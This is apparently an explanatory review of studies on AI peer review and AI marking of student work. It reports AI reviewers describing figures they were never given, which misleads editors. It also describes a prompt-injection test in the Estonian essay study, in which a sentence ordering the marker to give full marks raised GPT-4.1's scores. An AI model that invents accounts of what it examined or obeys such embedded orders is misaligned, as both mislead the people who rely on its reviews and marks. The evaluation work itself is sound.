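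In 37 comments, the scientists pointed out that an AI reviewer had said something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 said that a study of future air pollution in China had failed to correct a known bias in climate models, although the study gave an equation for the correction and several lines of explanation. Kim and colleagues blame these errors on the limited amount of text a model can process at once. When an AI reviewer reaches that limit, it summarises what it has read, and the summary can omit the passage that answers its objection.

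### AI reviews at AAAI-26

The AAAI-26 conference used AI reviews alongside human ones. Biswas and colleagues invited authors, reviewers and senior committee members to rate both kinds, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents said how far they agreed with statements about a review, on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). They did worse on the other three, as respondents thought they overemphasised minor issues, made more technical errors of their own and gave slightly more unhelpful suggestions.

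Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. These percentages measure opinion among people who chose to answer. The overall comparison between AI and human reviews may also be skewed, because authors supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors tend to be harsher than committee members about any review of their work, the overall gaps exaggerate the AI's lead. The gaps within each group are safer to use and were consistently larger among authors than among committee members.

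Committee members saw the two kinds of review as complementary. Of those who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns that a human would have struggled to catch, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% also agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

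Biswas and colleagues checked all 1,356 references in a random sample of 100 AI reviews. Inventing references is a familiar weakness of LLMs, but every cited work existed, and only one reference had an error, which was the wrong venue. The system's web search and its instructions to cite published work probably helped.

Nobody knows whether the AI reviews changed which papers AAAI accepted, because every paper in full review received one and there was no comparison group. Of the committee members who answered, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. These self-reports are weak evidence because people often don't know what influenced them.

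### AI feedback for human reviewers

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that ICLR ran during reviewing for its 2025 conference. The system tested commented on human reviews but did not assess papers itself. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a report, the system could privately suggest changes to vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. One reviewer had asked how a paper's method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table that seemed to contain the answer, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about a newer Llama model and a specific dataset.

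The organisers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. So the feedback seems to have prompted revisions to roughly one in six of the reviews that received it.

Thakkar and colleagues also asked two AI researchers to compare 100 of the revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which. The researchers preferred the revision 89% of the time. But these reviews came from people who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so the figure does not describe the average reviewer. Across all the reviews selected for feedback, length increased by only about 14 words more than in the control group.

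Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers in the feedback group, and those reviewers wrote 5.5% longer responses. This suggests a livelier discussion, though longer replies are not necessarily better. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for papers with none, but the difference was not statistically significant. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* explains that the system's goal was to improve discussion, not to argue for or against the paper, so a large effect on acceptance would have been surprising.

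*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers about the tool and interviewed nine of them. On a seven-point scale, the reviewers rated the feedback slightly above neutral for relevance (4.51) and slightly below for constructiveness (3.88). One had made "some language changes, but not my decisions", while another called the feedback useless. They generally welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to evaluate the paper.

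Of the 51 reviewers surveyed, 78.4% said they had considered revising their review and 56.9% said they had edited it. That editing rate is about twice the rate in the trial, so the survey probably attracted unusually engaged reviewers. More experienced reviewers were less likely to make changes, perhaps because they were less willing to or because their reviews needed less improvement.

### Planted errors

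People can say whether a review helped them, but they often can't tell what it missed. Researchers can measure what reviews miss by inserting known errors into papers and counting how many the reviews mention.

Biswas and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to create 783 flawed versions of 120 papers from the previous AAAI conference. The AAAI-26 system, which ran on GPT-5 from August 2025, detected 63.9% of the flaws. A simple review prompt detected 42.9%, so the system's separate stages and checks made a substantial difference. The full system was best at correctness, where it found 76.4% of the flaws, and worst at significance, where it found 44.8%. The stage devoted to significance detected 53.2% of the significance flaws, but some were left out of the final review.

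An audit from August found much worse results with older models. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested Pixtral-Large-2411 from November 2024 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B from January 2025 on submissions to ICLR 2026, which are too recent for either model to have seen in training. Both models can process images, and anyone can download and run them.

Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers. For example, a 2.25-fold speed-up might be changed to 2.5-fold in the abstract but not in the results. With an ordinary review prompt, two models caught 12.1% of the errors. Adding one sentence that told them to cross-check the paper's claims raised this to 22.2%. Detection rates varied widely by type of error. Pixtral, one of the models, caught about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, but with the ordinary prompt neither model noticed when a sentence reversed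 the direction of a trend.

The two models caught fewer errors and gave higher scores when they received the figures as well as the text. Neither reliably checked a planted error against the figure that contradicted it. When they received only the text, half of their reviews described figures, although they had been instructed to write "not assessable". An editor who reads a detailed comment on a figure will assume that the reviewer has looked at it.

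The audit found that attaching a prestigious or an obscure university to a paper had almost no effect on the scores either model gave or the errors it caught, although human reviewers are known to favour prestigious authors and earlier studies found similar biases in LLMs.

The detection rates of 12.1% and 63.9% are not directly comparable, because the tests used different models, prompts and errors. Neither test established how many of the planted errors human reviewers would have caught. Both also counted the planted errors that were found but not the false alarms, so a long review that criticizes everything would score well.

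### Why a helpful review can be a poor basis for acceptance

AI reviewers seem to be weakest at judging how serious a paper's problems are and how the paper compares with others, which the people who decide on acceptance need to know. Almost any paper can be improved, so a reviewer might give every author useful suggestions without helping anyone choose between papers.

Suppose an AI reviewer makes five points about each of two papers. The first paper has five small faults. The second has four small faults, and its model was also tested on the data used to train it, which makes the main result worthless. Both authors might find their review helpful, but unless the reviewer recognises how much that last fault matters, the two reviews will look equally negative.

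The consequences of a wrong suggestion from an AI also depend on who reads it. An author who knows the paper can dismiss it after a minute's thought, but if a senior committee member who has not read the paper closely believes it, it could lead to a rejection.

Alharbi's audit shows that AI ratings may differ little between weak and strong papers. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average score of 3.4, borderline papers 5.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. The two models, working from the text alone, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Alharbi also had Qwen make the final decisions as an editor, and these matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted any paper with an average AI score of at least 6.

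Newer models give inflated scores too. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, generated AI reviews for 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. GPT-based reviewers gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude-based ones 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. The AI scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the human scores, so the models ranked the papers very differently from the human reviewers. This is a larger problem than inflation, which an editor could correct by subtracting a few points from every score.

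Baumann and colleagues then examined real ICLR 2026 reviews, some of which a detector had labelled as fully AI-generated. For 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews, they tested how well the scores from each predicted acceptance. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. The AUC was 0.822 for human scores and 0.710 for AI scores, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

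AI scores therefore predicted acceptance somewhat, but less well than human scores did. The gap may overstate the difference in quality, because most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging several scores reduces noise. Acceptance is also an imperfect standard, since human committees often disagree and the scores themselves influence the decision.

AI scores are also open to gaming. In the same study, changes that were almost entirely stylistic, with no new experiments, raised the AI scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale and made the papers more similar to one another. If venues relied on such scores, authors would learn to write in whatever style scored well. A score meant to reflect the science should not depend much on style when the results stay the same, although clearer writing deserves some credit.

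AI assistance may change what human reviewers emphasize. In *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that reviews with signs of AI assistance at ICLR and NeurIPS spent more space on summary and less on originality. They also cite an earlier analysis of ICLR 2024, in which AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores and the papers that received them were more likely to be accepted. Neither finding proves that AI caused the difference, because reviewers who use AI may have less time or be less familiar with the topic, and either could affect their reviews even without AI.

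### Why five agreeing AI reviews are not five opinions

When five AI reviewers find the same flaw in a paper, their agreement may give an editor less reason to believe the flaw is real than agreement among five independent human reviewers would, because AI models learn from similar data and can make the same mistakes.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each reviewer's score equals the paper's true quality plus an error. Let the errors have variance σ² and let any two reviewers' errors have correlation ρ. Then the average of *n* scores has an error variance of

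σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*.

If the reviewers' errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and five reviews reduce the variance to 0.2σ². If ρ is 0.5, five reviews reduce it only to 0.6σ², while two independent reviews would reduce it to 0.5σ². Each additional reviewer helps less, and when ρ is 0.5, no number of reviewers can bring the variance below 0.5σ².

Nobody knows the value of ρ for AI reviewers, because the papers' true quality is unknown. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers, but some of that could reflect real quality that they all recognised. The 2014 NeurIPS experiment showed that human reviewers' scores also have a lot in common. However, AI reviewers agree fairly strongly with each other but very weakly with people. This looks worrying because it suggests that much of what their scores have in common is something other than quality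 as human reviewers see it.

AI reviews also resemble one another more than human reviews do. Baumann and colleagues converted each review into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, and measured the cosine similarity between vectors. Identical texts would score 1. Human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811, compared with 0.882 for AI reviews. For reviews of different papers, the average was 0.470 among humans, 0.553 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.646 for GPT-5.1. Some of the similarity among AI reviews comes from stock questions. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

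In the real ICLR 2026 reviews, the difference was much smaller. The average similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest. Real reviewers use many models and prompts, which may produce more variety, and some of the reviews that weren't fully AI-generated still had AI help.

Vectors capture style as well as substance, so two reviews could score as similar because they sound alike. Kim and colleagues mostly avoid this problem. They paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. This was true of 3.4% of pairs from two humans, 5.1% of pairs from a human and an AI, and 20.9% of pairs from two AIs. The AI reviewers ran on models from three companies, so using several suppliers does not guarantee independent opinions.

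The same data show that a single AI reviewer can add variety to a human panel. An AI repeated 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as the 25.8% repeated by a second human. But even three AI reviewers together repeated only 46.3% of the human criticisms, although they commented on most of the same parts of the papers. An editor who replaced a whole human panel with AI reviewers would therefore lose about half of the points that people would have made. If an editor has money for one more review, an AI is a reasonable choice when all the existing reviews are human, but it is much less useful when several are already from AI.

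### How far the results apply to late-2026 models

All these tests used models that their developers have since replaced, and some of the models were old when the results appeared.

| Test | AI models | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, expert ratings | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro (late 2025) | Usefulness and correctness of criticisms |
| Biswas and colleagues, survey | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Perceived usefulness |
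| Biswas and colleagues, planted errors | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Error detection |
| Alharbi | Pixtral-Large-2411 (November 2024), Qwen2.5-VL-72B (January 2025) | Error detection and score accuracy |
| Baumann and colleagues, generated reviews | Mainly GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025) | Score accuracy and similarity |
| Baumann and colleagues, real reviews | Unknown | Agreement of scores with decisions |
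| Thakkar and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Changes to human reviews, effect on decisions |

Alharbi's detection rates are the least safe to apply to current models, because models could quickly get better at reading figures, comparing numbers and keeping track of a long paper. They could also quickly become less likely to overlook passages in the manuscript, as Claude Opus 4.5 and other models did in some cases. It is less clear that better models will agree with one another less, since they might agree more if they all become more accurate.

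Some evidence suggests that newer models do not necessarily write better reviews. Kim and colleagues built an automatic benchmark from 78 papers, in which an AI judge applies the same standards as the scientists. The benchmark measures precision, the share of an AI reviewer's criticisms that are fully positive, and recall, the share of fully positive human criticisms that the AI reviewer also makes. The harmonic mean of the two, called F1, was 50.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 50.5 for its successor, Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4 scored 41.4, lower than GPT-5.2 at 47.4, because it made fewer of the points that humans had made.

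These scores partly depend on how the researchers set up the test. When a modified version of their reviewing system allowed GPT-5.4 as many as fifteen criticisms instead of five, its recall rose from 26.6% to 42.3% and its precision did not fall. Recall also counts only problems that human reviewers raised, so an excellent AI reviewer that found different problems could get a mediocre score.

Two conferences are now running better-designed experiments, according to Baumann and colleagues. NeurIPS 2026 randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with an LLM they can use freely, or with more structured AI help. Senior committee members then assess the reviews without knowing which group each reviewer was in. EMNLP 2026, a language-technology conference, shows AI reviews only to authors, after they have replied to their human reviewers, and asks them how accurate and relevant the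 AI reviews are. This experiment can measure how useful AI reviews are to authors, but it doesn't affect acceptance. The NeurIPS experiment can show whether AI helps people write better reviews, which neither the AAAI pilot nor the expert ratings of AI criticisms could establish.

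## How well AI marks student work

AI marking is easier to test than AI peer review because students' scripts usually come with a mark scheme and marks from people who have applied it. In recent tests, the best models were more accurate than a typical human grader on a programming exam, and models did well on short answers and clearly photographed mathematics. They were worse at marking essays because they tended to give middling marks to good and bad work alike. The results depended heavily on the exam and the prompt, and some common statistics can make inaccurate marking look accurate.

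### Four measures of agreement

Suppose a person and an AI system both mark *n* essays, and essay *i* gets *h*ᵢ from the person and *a*ᵢ from the AI. The mean difference shows whether the AI is generous or harsh overall:

mean difference = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ) ÷ *n*.

Marks that are too high cancel out marks that are too low, so a mean difference of zero can hide large errors. The mean absolute error avoids this by ignoring the direction of each gap:

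mean absolute error = Σ|*a*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ| ÷ *n*.

The correlation *r* measures how closely the two sets of marks follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. If *ā* and *h̄* are the two averages, then

*r* = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*) ÷ √[Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² × Σ(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)²].

Adding ten to every AI mark, or halving them all, would leave *r* unchanged.

Quadratic weighted kappa, or κ, compares the actual gaps with the gaps that would arise if someone dealt the AI's marks out to the essays at random:

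κ = 1 − (average of (*a*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)² over the essays) ÷ (average of (*a*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)² over every pairing of an AI mark with a human mark).

Perfect agreement gives a value of 1, and handing out the marks at random gives about 0. Because the gaps between marks are squared, one gap of ten marks counts as much as a hundred gaps of one mark.

Here is an invented example with four essays.

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Average |
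|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mark | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 60 |
| AI mark | 58 | 60 | 64 | 67 | 62.25 |
| Difference | +13 | +5 | −1 | −8 | +2.25 |

The mean absolute error is 6.75 marks, although the difference in means and the correlation alone would make the AI look like an excellent marker. The means differ by only 2.25, and the correlation is 0.99 because the AI puts the essays in the right order with roughly proportional gaps. The squared differences between the two sets of marks average 64.75, against 142.25 over all 16 pairings, so κ is 1 − 64.75/142.25, or about 0.54. The AI gives the best essay eight marks fewer than the person does, and the weakest thirteen more. In a British university, where the main boundaries are at 40, 50, 60 and 70, the person's marks fall in four different degree classes, and the AI's mark falls in the same class for only one essay.

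These marks would be easy to correct. Multiplying each AI mark's distance from the mean of 62.25 by 3.2, then adding the result to 60, gives roughly 46, 53, 66 and 75. However, the university would need some human marks to know how much to spread the AI marks out. Real correlations are also much lower than 0.99, and spreading the marks out then magnifies the errors along with the differences in quality.

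### Essays

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 781 year 9 essays and 764 year 12 essays from Estonia's national trial exams. Two assessors had scored each essay from 0 to 3 on nine criteria, for a total out of 27. The researchers gave the models the official criteria one at a time and compared the models' totals with the average of the two assessors' totals.

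| Model | Year 9: mean difference | Mean absolute error | In human range | Year 12: mean difference | Mean absolute error | In human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% | – | – | – |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% | – | – | – |

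The smallest error, 2.66 points, is about a tenth of the scale. Karjus and colleagues conclude that the models' accuracy is comparable to that of human raters. They also conclude that the models' scores always stay within the human range, but by their own figures between 32% and 64% of the totals fell outside it. The range is also generous, because its lower end is the sum of the lower human scores on each criterion and its upper end is the sum of the higher ones. If one assessor gives 2 and 1 on two criteria and the other gives 1 and 2, both totals are 3, but the range runs from 2 to 4.

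Human marking is not very consistent either. In the real 2023 year 12 exam, 5.5% of 7,220 essays needed a third assessor because the first two differed by more than 30%, and about half of the 69 appeals raised the score. Conventional software that counted features such as the number of corrections needed marked spelling, punctuation and formatting better than the LLMs did, though it had the advantage of awarding fractions of a point.

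In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (August 2026), Kay, Rutherford and colleagues wanted to know whether students could use ChatGPT to estimate their mark before submitting. They had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words on seven criteria, using four sets of prompts.

The models' overall marks were often close to the human ones on average, but they were usually somewhat higher and much less spread out. As in the invented example, weak essays tended to gain marks and strong ones to lose them, so a student with a weak draft could think it was reasonably good. When Kay and colleagues had the models mark 15 of the essays five times, a criterion mark typically varied by about five points either way, which is a lot in a course where most marks lie between 52 and 75.

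OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, the report of a Cambridge-led project, found the same thing with newer models. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on psychology essays from three universities, chose the best of several prompting strategies, and combined the three models' marks. Spearman's ρ in the table is the correlation between the two rankings of the essays.

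| University | Same degree class | Average gap in marks | κ | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

At Cambridge, agreement (κ) was close to what the researchers would expect between two human markers, but the AI still put more than a third of the essays in a different class. The study used 761 essays by 125 students, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI grading risks 'homogenised' university marking, Cambridge study warns*, so each university's figures are based on only about 40 students on average.

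All three models gave several marks fewer than the human marker to essays marked at 75, and several more to essays marked at 50. Part of this would happen with a second human marker too. An essay with a 75 may have had a generous first marker, so a new marker will on average give it less. (The effect is stronger in the bioscience study, where one person marked each essay and the researchers picked essays to cover the range of marks.) But a second person's marks would normally be about as spread out as the first person's. In the OPRAISE study, the spread of the AI marks was only 0.47 to 0.82 times that of the human marks, depending on the model and university. This narrower spread is better evidence of a fault than the marks that individual essays gained or lost. Neither changing the prompts nor combining the models fixed it.

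The evidence on feedback is more favourable. In OPRAISE's focus groups, staff and students found it hard to tell AI feedback from human feedback of the same length. *Marking the Markers*, a conference abstract by Brookes, compares GPT-5 with three human markers on creative-writing essays. After seeing some marked examples, GPT-5 was 5.6 times as consistent as the human markers, and its feedback was rated 61% more actionable. However, the study covered only ten essays, and consistency does not show that the marks were accurate.

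### Short answers, code and mathematics

AI marking seems to work better when the mark scheme leaves less to interpretation. Kay and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 in which LLMs' marks for shorter answers were reproducible and agreed with human marks, and a 2026 study in which LLMs agreed very poorly with human assessments of doctoral theses. Karjus and colleagues mention earlier research in which LLMs marked clear-cut short answers well but needed human help with borderline ones.

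Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, compared AI marking of structured questions, essays and scientific plots, using models that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that the validity of the marks depends on how far a task can be marked against explicit criteria. This fits the difference in exam marking between checking a short answer against the mark scheme and judging an essay.

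The strongest result for AI comes from a computer-vision exam that 570 students took, reported in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026). Two human graders marked each code submission out of 35, and their marks differed by 2.61 on average. Gemini 3 Flash's marks differed from the average of their two marks by 1.64.

The comparison gives the AI a slight advantage, as Habibullah and colleagues acknowledge. If each grader's errors are independent with variance σ², the gap between two graders has variance 2σ². An AI with errors of the same size would differ from the graders' average with variance σ² + σ²/2, or 1.5σ², because averaging halves the variance of the graders' errors. If the errors are roughly normal, the AI's mean absolute error would be √(1.5/2), or 87%, of the average gap between the graders. An AI no better than a human grader should then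 have a mean absolute error of about 2.26 on this exam, and Gemini 3 Flash's was clearly lower.

A fairer test, which treated the AI as a third marker, led to the same conclusion. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more accurate than a human marker, GPT-5.5 was about as accurate, and Claude Opus 5 was less accurate. The choice of human marker also mattered, because some pairs of human markers differed by less than one mark on average and others by more than three.

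To mark handwritten mathematics, an AI must also read the handwriting. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (Levine, Aenlle and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on 600 photographed solutions to five questions from two university courses. The instructor's mark scheme listed separate items, such as a correct intermediate step. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95% of its decisions on these items matching the instructor's. About 87% of its errors came from misreading the work and the rest from misapplying the scheme.

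If errors were independent, a grader that was right on 95% of items would mark all seven items of a question correctly only about 70% of the time. Errors caused by a bad photo probably cluster, which would make the true figure higher. In one case the photo was sideways, and Gemini's transcription contained a correct answer that the student had not written.

Checks on the image could prevent some of these errors. Students could already preview and crop their photos, and Levine and colleagues suggest also showing them the transcription. Levine and colleagues think Gemini 3 Flash is accurate enough for practice questions, but not for high-stakes exams. Having people review the uncertain items is a stronger safeguard, but it can use up much of the time saved. In an earlier calculus exam that Levine and colleagues cite, review improved GPT-5's agreement with human graders, but people had to look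 at 70% of the items.

The results were worse on a discrete mathematics exam with proofs and algorithms, even with newer models. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) tested six configurations of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on 28 students' answers to seven questions. The lowest mean absolute error for the exam total was 8.0 marks, and the human totals spanned only about 30 marks.

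Sapkota and Murshed first used a strict prompt. After seeing how harsh the marks were, they wrote a second prompt that gave more credit for partial reasoning, and it reduced the errors of all six configurations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the mean absolute error on the total fell from 12.7 to 8.0, but the correlation also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. The marks got closer to the human ones while the ranking of students apparently got worse. With 28 students, the drop in correlation could easily be chance, but studies should report both measures because one can improve while the other gets worse. The second prompt also needs a test on new scripts, since the researchers wrote it in response to these.

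### When one sentence ruins the marks

Teachers who use AI for marking will want to adjust the prompt, but a small change can make the marks much less accurate. Habibullah and colleagues added a short introduction to their prompt that told the model to be a harsh teaching assistant, and tested it on 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On the computer-vision exam, the error rose to at least 8 marks out of 35 for 14 of the models. Three gave almost everyone zero.

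The damage came from two instructions, and the word "harsh" had little effect. One instruction was to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and the other was to "never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly". The second contradicted the mark scheme, which did give partial credit. The researchers checked two sets of results by hand and found that 20% of the zeros in one set and 43% in the other came with an explanation that listed partial credit. Teachers could spot the contradiction by reading the explanations, but would miss it if they only imported the scores into a spreadsheet.

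The commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic marked more harshly under the same instructions, but their marking did not break down. Larger open-weight models were not reliably safer than smaller ones, but training did work. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open-weight models on about 3,900 examples of marked work from two exams. Afterwards the models were at least as accurate as a human grader, and the harsh introduction changed their average error by no more than about a third of a mark.

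Earlier marking in the same conversation can also shift the marks. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, used Grok 4.1 Fast to mark 50 graduate students' reports on research papers. Grok gave significantly different marks when the previous reports and grades stayed in the conversation than when it marked each report separately. The rankings changed too, so a student's place could depend partly on whose report came before. Starting a new conversation for each student's work removes this problem, but it doesn't make the marks accurate. Across all 180 reports, Grok's best run put 55% of those with low human grades in its bottom 40%, while a random order would put 40% there.

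### Comparing scripts instead of marking them

In comparative judgement, judges do not award marks. They look at two scripts side by side and choose the better one. After many judges have made many choices, software works out a scale that best explains which scripts won. A standard model for this gives each script a value. If two scripts have values *x* and *y*, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

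*e*^(*x* − *y*) ÷ (1 + *e*^(*x* − *y*)).

When two scripts have equal values, each wins half the time. A script that is one unit ahead wins about 73% of the time, and one that is two units ahead wins about 88%.

No More Marking, a British company that runs these assessments for schools, has added AI judges. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026), written by the company's director of education and its chief executive, reports that two people choose the same piece of creative writing about 85% of the time, while an AI judge and a person agree 82–83% of the time. When the company split schools between human and AI judges, pupils' results correlated from one session to the next about equally well in both groups. The AI judges' results also showed children's writing improving quickly at first and then more slowly, as earlier research predicts.

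Comparing scripts in pairs should suit LLMs, because a judge who has to pick a winner cannot give a middling mark to be safe. But two judges who guessed would agree half the time, and agreement also depends on the scripts, since it is easy to choose between a very good story and a very bad one. A ranking doesn't show which scripts deserve a pass, so people still have to decide where the boundaries go.

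These figures come from a company that sells the service, so independent researchers would need to repeat the tests. Christodoulou says she cannot find a systematic way to trick the AI judges, which is encouraging but no substitute for having outsiders try. The company still includes human judgements because she wants pupils to learn to write in ways that people appreciate.

### Marks that change with the writer

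An AI marker could agree well with people on average and still treat some students unfairly. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested this in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 correct answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing, and made three altered versions of each, one with grammatical errors, one in informal English and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They told Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two open-weight models from 2024, to grade only the content and ignore the style.

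Both models marked the altered essays down anyway. The table shows the average loss on a ten-point scale.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, the penalties were mostly close to zero. A marker can check that *x* = 4 solves an equation however the student explains it, but the wording of an essay is harder to separate from its argument. This also makes the essay result harder to interpret, because a rewrite in slang might be less precise, and no human markers graded the altered essays to check. The researchers also wrote the answers themselves, and newer models may follow the instruction better. Still, the study gives an exam board good reason not to assume that telling a model to ignore style will be enough.

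What a model is told about the student can also affect its feedback. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) describes a Stanford study in which Mei Tan and Lena Phalen gave models the same 600 essays by 13- and 14-year-olds with different descriptions of the writer. In one example, a student described as high-achieving got advice on dealing with counterarguments, while one described as struggling got spelling corrections and a rewritten sentence. The study covered feedback, not marks, and its newest models, including GPT-4o, are from 2024. Some teachers may want feedback to take account of a student's needs, but a marker seldom needs a description of the student, so the simplest precaution is to leave it out.

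### Why agreement is not validity

Validity concerns what a mark means. The agreement statistics all take the human mark as the standard, though human marks are imperfect. If human marks on an exam have a reliability of 0.64, two equally reliable markers will correlate at 0.64. Even an AI that found every student's true score would correlate with one of them at only √0.64, or 0.8. Some of an AI's apparent errors would therefore be the marker's. Christodoulou and Wheadon say that most of the large disagreements they found between AI and human judges came from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. Somebody has to read the scripts to find this out, because the statistics count every disagreement against the AI.

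An AI system can also agree closely with human markers while relying on the wrong features. In the OPRAISE study, the AI systems gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with more varied vocabulary, more complex sentences and more connecting words. Human marks had almost no relationship with these features. The effects were small, but agreement measured on older essays would not show how much marks would rise once students started writing to suit the AI.

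In one of two tests of this kind in the Estonian study, Karjus and colleagues ended 100 student essays with a sentence ordering the AI marker to award full marks. GPT-4.1 gave these essays an average of 6.43 more points out of 27, and every essay gained at least two. The researchers had not protected the prompt, and a person reading the essay would probably notice the sentence, but the earlier agreement figures did not reveal this weakness.

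Karjus and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays based on the marking criteria and then mark them. It gave 19 of them full marks. Of the 764 student essays, one human assessor gave full marks to seven and the other to two, and no essay got full marks from both. The AI essays might have been excellent, or GPT-4.1 might favour its own style. They did not report human marks for the AI essays, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

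A second AI marker is a weak check because AI marks that agree, like AI peer reviews that agree, are not independent opinions. In the OPRAISE study, each pair of models agreed with a κ above 0.74, while the models' combined marks agreed with human markers at only 0.33 to 0.61. Despite the higher agreement between models, all three chose the same degree class for only 56% of the essays.

### Why results from one exam don't carry over to another

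OPRAISE used the same three models on the same subject at all three universities, yet agreement on the degree class ranged from 35% to 63%. In Estonia, Gemini 2.0 Flash marked year 9 essays too harshly and year 12 essays too generously, although the criteria for the two were very similar, so a correction that worked for one year group would have made the marks for the other less accurate.

Habibullah and colleagues found the same problem when they repeated their experiment on a machine-learning exam with 1,038 students. The 17 open-weight models' accuracy ranking on the first exam did not predict their ranking on the second (correlation −0.07). One of the worst models on the first exam was statistically indistinguishable from the best on the second. The harsh introduction, which had improved none of the models on the first exam, improved seven on the second and worsened ten. Most models had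 been too generous on the second exam, so telling them to withhold marks sometimes cancelled out part of the error.

Some of the variation arises because κ depends on how widely the marks vary as well as on the size of the AI's errors. Suppose an AI is always wrong by five marks, alternately too high and too low. If the human marks are 45, 55, 65 and 75, the AI gives 50, 50, 70 and 70, and κ is 0.89. If the human marks are 57, 59, 61 and 63, the AI gives 62, 54, 66 and 58, and κ is 0. The errors are the same size, but in the second class they are large compared with the differences between students. This may partly explain why Cambridge and Nottingham had the same average gap of 5.2 marks but very different values of κ. To interpret a high κ from elsewhere, a university therefore needs to know how widely the marks varied there.

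Other differences are harder to correct for, such as what each department thinks deserves a first and how much interpretation each question requires. OPRAISE recommends that each university test the system it is considering on its own assignments and keep monitoring it afterwards. The test should use the final wording of the prompt, since one added sentence can change the results completely.

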